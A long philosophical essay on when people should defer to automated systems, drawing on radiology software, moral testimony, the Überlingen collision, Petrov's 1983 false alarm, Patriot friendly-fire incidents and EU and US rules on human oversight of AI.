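The software is perfectly calibrated here, since one in five of these patients has cancer. But a patient with a scar has only a 5 per cent chance of cancer. If the hospital follows up scans above 10 per cent, the radiologist should override the flag. So a good overall record isn't enough reason for her to ignore what she knows. She also has to find out what the software takes into account, or how well it does on patients like this one.

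If software shows a radiologist only a flag, her own evidence may still be informative, even when the software has already used all of it. Suppose that half of the flagged scans have a 20 per cent probability of cancer and half have an 80 per cent probability. A flag alone then means a 50 per cent chance of cancer. If she also sees a spiky mass, which is typical of the higher-probability group, she should think cancer considerably more likely than that. If the software displayed the probability for each scan, she would learn nothing more about the chance of cancer from seeing the mass.

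Software can be more accurate than a radiologist without screening off her opinion. If her errors and the software's are independent, the software is right on about 97 per cent of the scans on which they agree and 69 per cent of those on which they disagree. Following it every time still gives the most right answers, but she should be less confident when they disagree. If a treatment is worth giving only when the diagnosis is at least 80 per cent likely to be right, she should order another test after a disagreement. If she had entirely replaced her opinion with the software's, she would be 90 per cent sure in both cases and would treat too many people.

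### Weighing the verdict with everything else

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people without defences against a bad authority. Suppose a member of a closed religious community regards its leader as an authority, and he tells her that women are less intelligent than men. If his word replaces her own reasons, she cannot count the clever women she knows as evidence against it. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) concerns experts who exploit such trust, as a doctor might by telling a patient that abuse is part of the treatment. A defender can answer that preemption applies only to genuine authorities, and that the leader and the doctor are not genuine authorities. But to find that out, their victims may need the reasons they have set aside.

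Lange thinks the standard objections are more serious when the authority is a machine. Authorities can overlook something a layperson knows, and users impressed by a machine's record may assume without checking that it has already considered their reasons, and so that the screening-off condition holds. A machine may also influence what else its users read, which makes its mistakes harder to discover. This is a greater worry with a chatbot or a news feed than with software that marks scans. Finally, a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis in place of her own reasoning has no reasons with which to develop or defend it.

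People also grant authority to machines without knowing the machines' record on the task. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that many now do so when generative AI summarises patients' consultations or assesses job applications. It holds that legitimate authority requires sufficient understanding of what the particular technology does.

Lange recommends a *total-evidence* view, on which a machine's output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. In practice, he says, a user should defer to a machine that qualifies as an authority unless one of these conditions holds:

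- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the machine;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same error;
- a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees with it;
- the user has independent reasons that it plausibly did not consider.

The earlier operation is an example of the last condition.

Preemption and the total-evidence view conflict less than their names suggest. When a person's evidence adds nothing to the machine's verdict, weighing everything correctly gives that evidence no weight, so both views lead to the same belief. When the evidence does add something, the total-evidence view is right, because ignoring relevant information cannot make an ideal reasoner more accurate. The remaining case for preemption applies to people who are not ideal reasoners. The bail judges who overrode a risk score had more information than the algorithm,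 but most did worse with it. They might have done better with a rule to defer than with advice to consider everything.

Lange's own rule is a sensible compromise because it makes deference the default and lists the exceptions. It is less likely to stop experts from losing their skills. Lange claims that it will, because they will have to stay alert to notice the exceptions. But breast-screening readers also had every reason to stay alert, and they still found far fewer of the cancers the software missed when they used it.

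The exceptions would be easier to notice if machines showed when they were likely to be wrong. Lange observes that they do not hesitate or doubt themselves as a human expert might. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examines how well an AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which it calls metacognitive sensitivity. Greater sensitivity can make the user's decisions more accurate, so a more sensitive AI may be the better adviser even if it is slightly less accurate. A person who is very poor at the task gains little from this sensitivity and should always follow the AI. That fits the argument for preemption, because her opinion would seldom be reliable enough to justify changing the answer, even when the AI was unsure.

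### Is the software an expert or an instrument?

Zagzebski was thinking of human authorities, but some philosophers extend the kind of trust she describes to machines by analogy. A patient can reasonably trust a specialist whose reasoning he can't follow, so it seems that he could also trust a reliable AI whose workings he can't follow.

In the PhilPeople abstract for "Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems", Eloïse Boisseau (2026) disputes that experts and AI systems can both count as black boxes that deserve the same blind trust just because both are somewhat opaque. In her talk *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also complains that people unscrupulously present AI systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses.

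A specialist whose reasoning is hard to understand can still be trustworthy, because other specialists can question her, she is expected to admit when a case is outside her field, and a patient can sue her for negligence. Few of these safeguards apply to a program in the same way, although people can sue the company that sells it.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both an expert and a scientific instrument, and that AI may be a new case of this. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues take a third position in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, but that a person who has learned to use such a system well can form a hybrid with it that is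 both an expert and an authority. The proper object of trust would then be the radiologist together with her software.

These answers imply different things about how the software earns trust and who is at fault when it fails. If the software is an instrument, trust in it depends on tests under stated conditions, and a radiologist who uses it on an untested kind of scan is at fault for misusing it. If it resembles an expert, she might reasonably expect it to recognise an unfamiliar scan and warn her. On the hybrid view, a hospital would have to test both the software and how well its radiologists work with it.

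None of the labels settles whether a machine's verdict should replace one's own reasons. Parents who think a child feels feverish usually change their minds when a thermometer reads 37 degrees, although a thermometer understands nothing. Once they have the reading, the feel of the child's forehead adds no further evidence. But if the child has just been sucking an ice cube, they have good reason to doubt a reading taken in the mouth. The ice cube matters for the same reason as the earlier operation. The example also supports the warning in *Caveat usor* (2023) that people should never trust an AI system blindly, however well designed, because they may be wrong to think it trustworthy.

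### Four rules for disagreements in medicine

Hospitals need more definite guidance than "weigh all the evidence." In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) test three proposed rules on an invented case and then defend their own position.

A 75-year-old patient arrives at hospital short of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. Blood thinners would stop the clot from growing. But the patient has kidney disease, has bled from the gut before, and is afraid of bleeding again. Clots this small don't always need treatment, and the guidelines leave the decision to the doctor. PE-TER, an imaginary program whose recommendations are about as good as doctors', recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, Parker, would give none and watch the patient closely.

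| Rule | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|
| Defer to the program | Full dose of blood thinners |
| Let the doctor overrule it | Close monitoring, unless Dr Parker changes her mind |
| Ask a second doctor | Whatever the second doctor decides, after a delay |
| Look for the source of the disagreement | Perhaps a short course of blood thinners |

Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch (2021) argue that a doctor who cares about getting the answer right will align her verdict with a superior AI system's, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree with equal confidence about skin cancer. They think deferring to the algorithm could seem reasonable, since it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

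Pozzi and colleagues answer that many claims about AI outperforming doctors are inflated, and that a program may have no access to what a patient says or how ill he looks. But their example is a somewhat unfair test of the rule of deference, because the track-record argument requires the machine to be more reliable than the doctor, and PE-TER is only about as reliable. A treatment recommendation, unlike a diagnosis, also depends on how bad a bleed would be for this patient compared with a growing clot. The screening-off condition applies to claims that can be true or false. Dr Parker could not work out from even a perfect prediction of both risks which one the patient would rather take.

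Under many ethical and legal guidelines, doctors must be able to overrule a machine when necessary. Pozzi and colleagues point out that these guidelines don't define "necessary", so they give doctors the final decision without explaining how to make it well. Overruling a machine can also cause harm. In 2015, staff at Alton Towers, an English theme park, overrode a computer that had stopped a rollercoaster, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people.

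Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor in charge has to ask another doctor if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts her. Two doctors can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility for the decision, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and a machine cannot do. Their rule resembles the tie-breaker procedure that Berger and colleagues tested, but in that procedure the second person answered independently. A second doctor who hears the first doctor's reasons before answering may spot a bad argument or be talked into the same mistake.

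Dr Parker may have no time for a second opinion, because treatment for a dangerous clot has to start quickly. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues add that the rule does not cover cases where the doctor and the machine agree but are both wrong, which others call "false confirmation". This objection is weaker than it looks, because in the radiologist's example both are wrong on only about 3 per cent of the scans on which they agree, while the software is wrong on 31 per cent of those on which they disagree. A hospital with few spare doctors can sensibly have them check the disputed scans first, without assuming that the rest are all correct.

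Pozzi and colleagues reject a single standard procedure for all disagreements. They distinguish disagreements about what the evidence is, how much weight it deserves, and which outcomes matter. Unlike PE-TER, Dr Parker has seen and talked to the patient. Each recommendation guards against a serious risk, PE-TER's against the clot and hers against bleeding. She could repeat a test, look for further evidence, or change the dose. If PE-TER's recommendation makes her less sure about withholding treatment, she might choose a short course of blood thinners, which differs from both original recommendations.

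This describes good medical practice better than the other rules do, but it gives a hurried doctor little guidance. A compromise also isn't always safer. If a clot needs the full dose, a weaker treatment could fail to control it and still cause bleeding. The distinction between sources is more useful for choosing among the other rules. When a doctor has information that the program lacks, she has grounds to overrule it. When they differ over the same image and the program has a much better record, she should usually defer or ask a colleague. When they differ over which risk to take, she should ask the patient.

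### Committing in advance to follow the machine

All four rules except deference rely on the doctor's judgement at the moment of disagreement. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that this is often the wrong moment. His argument in *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a talk, has roughly these steps:

1. Human oversight of AI is useful only if people are good at it.
2. People using automated advice tend to mistake difficult cases for easy ones.
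3. They therefore follow the advice least when following it would help them most.
4. Someone who recognises this weakness should commit in advance to defer, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.
5. If decision-makers do not commit themselves, third parties are permitted to do it for them.

There is reasonable evidence for the second step, including the experiment in which people were poor at judging which images they would get wrong. But the fourth does not follow without a further premise, that deferring every time is better than deferring imperfectly. In the earlier example, a radiologist who followed 90 per cent accurate software only on the 200 scans that looked hard to her made 926 right decisions in 1,000, so a commitment to follow it every time would have cost her 26. If the software's accuracy is *a*, the two policies give

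- following it only when a scan looks hard: 746 + 200*a*
- following it every time: 1,000*a*

They are equal when *a* is about 0.93. Below that, she loses more by giving up her excellent judgement of easy scans than she gains on the hard ones. Above it, Himmelreich is right about her, even though she would still beat the software on the easy scans. His argument therefore gets stronger as machines improve, provided someone also keeps measuring how good the people are.

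A commitment can also allow exceptions that do not depend on how hard a case feels. Odysseus told his crew to untie him after they had passed the Sirens. A hospital's written rules could let radiologists override the software if the scan came from an untested machine, the patient's record is wrong, or the patient has had an earlier operation, all of which somebody else can check. The call workers in Allegheny County, who noticed that software was showing faulty scores, would have done harm if they had committed to following it unconditionally. But nobody can list every exception in advance, and a long list brings back the old errors of judgement.

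Others accept that people oversee machines badly but want to improve oversight instead of removing it. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes combining an AI's possible signals into fewer categories, with boundaries chosen to offset people's biases. For example, if radiologists act on scores above 0.9 but wrongly dismiss those between 0.7 and 0.9, the software could report every score above 0.7 as "high". This need not deceive radiologists who know what "high" includes, but those who would have used the exact score well lose information. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also expresses doubt that people can reliably catch errors by approving outputs one at a time, but it still regards oversight as a necessary safeguard and calls for building it into the structure of institutions.

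*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses a nearly opposite commitment, in which users record their own view before seeing the machine's. It also warns that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and for situations that demand skill, where oversight matters most. A radiologist who has deferred for five years may be unable to resume reading scans if the software fails. Himmelreich's policy would therefore need a way to keep people in practice, such as having them read a sample of scans without the software.

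The fifth step goes beyond the story of Odysseus, who asked to be bound. Binding another person without her agreement usually needs a stronger justification. A hospital often has one for binding a radiologist, because her mistakes harm patients, and it already requires her to follow many procedures she might not have chosen. The argument is much weaker for a patient deciding about her own treatment. If she refuses an operation that a program recommends, the program's accuracy gives nobody the right to perform it.

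### Can a machine have a track record on moral questions?

Suppose a man asks a doctor not to tell his mother that she has cancer. A program that has advised on thousands of similar requests recommends telling her. The doctor might accept the program's forecast of how the mother will react, but many philosophers think the doctor should not simply adopt its moral verdict.

Alison Hills (2009), in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology", gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but comes to believe that it is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she could not explain it to anyone or work out whether eating oysters is also wrong. Hills thinks that people have strong reason to seek moral understanding, which testimony alone seldom provides. Similarly, a doctor who followed the program without understanding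 its verdict could not explain it to the son. She might also treat the next patient the same way, although that patient had asked not to know.

In "Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism" (2011), Sarah McGrath raises a worry about evidence by comparing moral advisers with weather forecasters. We can check a forecast of rain by looking out of the window the next day, but checking a series of moral verdicts requires relying on moral judgements of our own. The track-record argument therefore has no neutral record to start from. In terms of the earlier condition, a person cannot estimate P(*h* | *v*) by counting cases, because she never observes whether *h* was true.

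Neither argument rules out moral deference altogether. Hills's argument gives the doctor a reason to seek understanding, but it doesn't justify doing the wrong thing while she lacks it. If she has to decide within the hour and knows that she tends to avoid painful conversations, following a wiser colleague may be better for the patient. People can also test whether a moral adviser gets the facts right and whether it changes its verdict when only the patient's race changes. But a program could pass both tests and still consistently recommend something cruel.

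The pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. McGrath's argument implies that the testing condition is hard to meet. Human leaders have never passed such a test either, but voters can remove a leader whose values turn out to be bad, and they might not be able to take back decisions from machines they had put in charge.

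### Owing someone reasons

A person may also be entitled to an explanation, even from an adviser that is nearly always right. Suppose a benefits office refuses a man's claim for disability support because a program judged him fit to work. When he asks why, the official replies that the program is right 95 per cent of the time. That may be a good reason for the official to believe the verdict, but the figure is the same for every applicant and doesn't explain why this man's claim was refused. If the program refuses 10,000 people and 5 per cent of the refusals are wrong, 500 people have a valid complaint but don't know what to dispute.

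This concern is partly about accuracy. If the official tells the man that his file shows he worked full time last year, the man can answer that the record belongs to someone else with the same name. The rest of the concern would remain even if explanations never exposed a mistake. A person whose income depends on a decision has a claim to hear why the office thinks it fair, and someone who gives reasons can be asked to defend them. Pozzi and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who must answer to patients by reconstructing the reasons for a treatment. A doctor who has replaced her reasons with an opaque verdict cannot do this, although she remains responsible for what happens.

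The duty does not always require an account of how the machine reached its answer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, yet they could tell patients that it worked and what the risks were. A woman who wants to know whether she has cancer may sensibly prefer the more accurate diagnosis to the one that is easier to explain. But the man in the benefits office is disputing how an institution applied its rules to him, so he needs to know which rule it applied and which facts it relied on. An official who accepts the program's verdict and then invents plausible reasons for it does not tell him either. If the real reasons can't be recovered from the program, the office could use it to choose which claims to examine more closely, and have an official decide those claims on grounds that the applicants can challenge.

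## Who should have the last word when stakes are high?

Some decisions have to be made immediately and can't be appealed, unlike a decision on a benefits claim, which an official can consider for a week and the applicant can challenge if it is wrong. On the night of 1 July 2002, near the German town of Überlingen on Lake Constance, the crew of a Russian airliner received contradictory instructions from a person and a machine. They followed the person, and 36 seconds after the machine's first instruction they collided with another aircraft, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

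### Two aircraft over Überlingen

The airliner, a Tupolev, was flying west with 69 people aboard. A Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying north at the same height. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will meet. If two aircraft are about to come too close, TCAS announces an evasive manoeuvre in each cockpit. The two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

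A single controller in Zurich was working at two radar screens ten feet apart while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning on his screen and tried to phone Zurich three times, but got no answer. The table follows the timeline in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

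| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of this, repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS announces a faster descent in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
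| 8 | TCAS announces a faster climb in the Tupolev |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had some excuse for following the controller. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS in one passage but called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions in another. The investigators believed the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

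A controller can see the whole area on radar, so his opinion would normally be good evidence. But the right manoeuvre for one aircraft depended on what the other was doing. Suppose, to simplify, that the planes miss each other only if one climbs and the other descends, and let *q* be the probability that the Boeing's crew obey TCAS and descend. The chance of a safe outcome is then

- *q* if the Tupolev climbs
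- 1 − *q* if the Tupolev descends

If *q* is 0.95, climbing is 19 times as likely to end safely. The controller's skill doesn't affect this ratio, because he had given the Boeing no instruction. The pilots couldn't rely on their eyes either, since the planes were approaching each other in the dark at more than 360 metres a second.

TCAS advice differs from an automated flag on a medical scan because two crews have to coordinate their responses. Independent judgment helps radiologists, since one may catch the other's mistake, but two crews judging independently may both choose to descend. Drivers have a similar reason to keep to the legal side of the road, whichever side they would have chosen. A rule that crews always follow the controller would also prevent conflicts if he always instructed both crews, but in this case the controller instructed only one. TCAS instructs both crews at once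 and doesn't depend on the radar and telephones on the ground.

A similar conflict had nearly caused a much worse disaster in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 with more than 400 people aboard to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS instructed them to climb, while the crew of a DC-10 followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots could see each other, and the 747 dived under the DC-10, seriously injuring nine people. Japan's recommendations that crews always follow TCAS reached the International Civil Aviation Organization a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

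In October 2002 the German investigators asked the same organisation to give TCAS priority over controllers. The organisation's procedures now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. There is an exception where complying would endanger the aircraft, for example by stalling it. Once a crew report that they are following TCAS, the controller must stop trying to change their course. Obeying a false alarm usually causes little disruption, because according to the FAA a typical manoeuvre was expected to change an aircraft's height by only 300 to 500 feet.

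### A missile warning in 1983

Acting on a false alarm could have been catastrophic on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow. Shortly after midnight, the computers processing data from early-warning satellites reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

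Petrov said afterwards that he distrusted the new system and that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Bayes' rule shows why these were good reasons. All the numbers here are invented for illustration:

- the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000;
- if there is an attack, the system gives a warning 90 per cent of the time;
- if there is no attack, it gives a warning on one night in 1,000.

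The odds of an attack after the warning are

1/100,000 × 0.9/0.001 = 0.009

which is a probability of about 0.9 per cent. A false alarm once in nearly three years sounds rare, but attacks are so much rarer that more than 99 warnings in 100 would be false.

Suppose also that a real attack would begin with so few missiles only 1 per cent of the time, whereas half of all malfunctions would show only a few. The odds fall to

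0.009 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.00018

or about 1 in 5,600. The fourth and fifth warnings add little to the first, because one fault can produce all five. Treating them as separate witnesses would be the same mistake as treating three safety valves in one burning factory as independent.

Petrov was much less confident, and later called his decision a 50-50 guess at best. With the figures above, the two pieces of evidence together multiply the original odds by 18, so he would have reached even odds if he had begun the night thinking an attack was about 5 per cent likely. That estimate was less absurd in 1983 than it sounds now, because Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

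Even at 50 per cent, there was a strong case for waiting. Nobody could call back a retaliatory strike, whereas Soviet submarines could still have retaliated after a real attack. Ground radar would also have detected real missiles within minutes, providing evidence independent of the satellites.

Petrov did not have the last word, though people often cite him as proof that a human must. He could only report to superiors, who might also have doubted the warning. And he is famous because he was right; an officer who dismissed a real attack as a false alarm would have reasoned in much the same way. His case is good evidence that an alarm about a very rare event needs independent confirmation, but we can learn little from it about how often officers are right to override alarms.

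### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers classify objects on radar and recommend which to shoot down. It can also fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members.

The British inquiry found that the software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's definition covered many such missiles from around the world, whether or not Iraq had them. The battery sent an electronic request for identification, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because of a power failure. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to the wider radar picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they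 believed a missile was heading for them. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet when it changed course.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge had ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The people at the controls formally had the final decision, but they made it without knowing, because the system was in automatic mode and readying the launchers was enough to launch.

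The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. The units therefore had millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. If the software made two million observations and got one in a million wrong, it would create two false targets. The Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the main phase of the war, so if crews had also fired at both false targets, 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, would have been mistakes. The Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the software.

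### What differed

| | Überlingen | Petrov | Tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 36 seconds | Minutes | About a minute |
| Base rate | Alarms usually mean that aircraft really are close | Attacks are far rarer than faults | Friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles |
| Independent evidence | A controller with an incomplete picture | Ground radar, if he waited | Little, because of poor communications |
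| If the machine is wrong and people obey | A small change of height | Possibly nuclear war | Two deaths |
| If it is right and they refuse | A collision | A delayed response | Perhaps the deaths of the battery's crew |
| Does someone else rely on their compliance? | Yes, the other crew | No | No |

Having little time to decide isn't always a reason to follow the machine. The Tupolev's crew and the Patriot's crew both had under about a minute, but following a mistaken TCAS instruction would have done the Tupolev very little harm, whereas acting on the Patriot system's error killed two people. The best default for an emergency depends on which error is worse, how common false alarms are, and whether somebody else is relying on the crew to comply.

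The Patriot case is the hardest of the three because both errors could kill. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would have protected the Tornado, but if the missile had been real, they might have died while checking. The army had better options before the emergency. It could have narrowed the software's definition to missiles Iraq was likely to use, and barred batteries without proper communications from firing on anything except ballistic missiles. These changes would have protected pilots without requiring anyone to second-guess a computer within a minute.

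### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has all four of these:

- *causal power*: she can change what the system does or what follows from it;
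- *epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- *self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

The Tupolev's crew could change course and wanted to survive, but they did not know the Boeing was descending. The officer who readied the launchers had power over them but did not know what his order would do. A guard watching a screen where nothing happens for weeks may lose self-control in this sense, because hardly anyone can concentrate for that long.

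Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, so "effective" means effective enough for the setting. They also list circumstances that can help oversight, hinder it, or do both. Accountability, for example, may keep an overseer alert, but if she has to file a report every time she overrides the system, she may let through recommendations she believes are wrong.

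The conditions are most useful for working out why human oversight fails. If a hospital's radiologists accept too many wrong flags, the hospital could check which condition isn't met. If the radiologists have no time to look at the scans, teaching them about automation bias won't help. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good results, however, unless "knowing enough" already includes being able to tell good advice from bad. The bail judges who did worse than a risk score had power, time to read a report and presumably good intentions. Researchers had to compare the judges' decisions with the algorithm's to find out that the judges lacked adequate knowledge.

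### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and judging whether somebody can repay a loan. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
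- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

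The clause on automation bias names a psychological effect, which Sterz and colleagues find out of place in a list of mostly technical requirements, since many other biases and exhaustion also matter. Awareness of the bias is also a weak remedy, since explaining it reduced only one of the two kinds of error in the flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list omits understanding the system's inputs. This is a serious gap, because the call workers in Allegheny County did well by checking the family histories that had gone into the scores.

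These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had entered into force that month. The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already covers some of the same decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

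In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

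Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how people use it. This test is sensible, but it is hard to prove how people used a score. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may have examined every application and found that the score was usually right. An investigator could tell which by checking how long staff spent on each file and whether they changed their minds when applicants supplied new facts. Checking only how often staff overrode the score would encourage banks to reverse a few decisions at random.

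Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use ideas from computability theory to distinguish three arrangements. In *trivial monitoring*, a person can only accept the machine's result or stop it. In *endpoint action*, a person makes one real choice after the machine finishes, such as picking one of several routes on a map. In *involved interaction*, a person repeatedly supplies judgements that affect what the machine does next. They argue that European law concentrates on the end of the process, when a person may face an answer they cannot assess, and that SCHUFA's scores had turned what looked like an endpoint choice into trivial monitoring. They recommend more involved interaction. That would help when people have relevant information that the machine lacks, but it also gives poor judges more chances to make a good prediction worse.

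The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander may exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch a system on. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts some that defend against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one, a task close to the Patriot's. The American government was stricter about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use them, and informing that decision would include a job like Petrov's.

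Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American proposals on government AI. California's September 2026 ban on dismissals decided by AI alone applies the same idea to private employers. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" does in Europe, because a manager who signs forty dismissals selected by software, without knowing any of the workers, exercises hardly any judgement.

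### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of them. His objection goes further than saying that the policies often fail:

1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what this condition asks of them.
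3. The condition therefore leaves the algorithms' faults in place.
4. It nevertheless makes the algorithms look safe, and makes the overseer look responsible for their faults.
5. Therefore oversight policies can legitimise systems that governments shouldn't use.

The second premise is too strong as a general claim. The call workers did notice faulty scores, and radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found more cancers with software than without it. But Green can make his case without the premise holding everywhere. If officials approve a system because somebody will oversee it, they should have evidence that this person can do so, and in most of the studies on overriding advice, the overseers could not. Green proposes, in Sterz and colleagues' summary, that institutions be required to supply such evidence before they rely on oversight. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly calls for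 stress tests of oversight that take people's incentives into account.

That demand is reasonable, because a test often takes little effort compared with the harm that missed errors can cause. A benefits office could plant files with known errors, as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If its staff catch only 15 in 100 of the planted errors, the office should judge the program roughly as if nobody were checking it.

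Oversight can also be worth having when it doesn't make decisions more accurate, because people who lose a benefit or a job are owed reasons. On this view, the overseer matters because she is accountable, meaning that she has the authority to correct mistakes and can lose her post if she abuses that authority.

This defence works better for appeals than for routine approval. In the earlier example, an office's program refused 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly. Officials who spend five minutes approving each refusal need about 830 hours, and because 95 per cent of the files are correct, they soon expect to find no mistakes. If 800 people appeal instead, including 400 of those wrongly refused, officials can spend an hour on each appeal, which takes 800 hours. Half of these files contain a mistake, and the applicants bring new evidence. But the other 100 people wrongly refused never appeal,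 perhaps because they are too ill or don't know that they can, so the office would still have to check a sample of the refusals that nobody disputes.

### Blaming someone who could not intervene

Accountability becomes unfair when it falls on a person who had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an overseer may absorb the blame for a failure and protect the company that built the system.

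Chiodo and colleagues describe the last seconds before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an employee at the wheel who was supposed to take over if something went wrong. The car detected the woman, who was crossing the road with a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software could not classify her as a pedestrian outside a marked crossing, and it spent 4.1 seconds treating her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react at all.

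Nobody could have used that warning. But the employee's job was to watch the road, and she had been looking down for about six seconds. American safety investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. The employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although it settled with the victim's family.

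Sterz and colleagues also claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together are what make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. Taken literally, this would excuse the employee in this case, because she did not know that anyone was in the road. The natural fix is to consider why she did not know. She and Uber can both be to blame, she for her ignorance if she could have kept watching, and Uber if it gave her a task that it knew people do badly.

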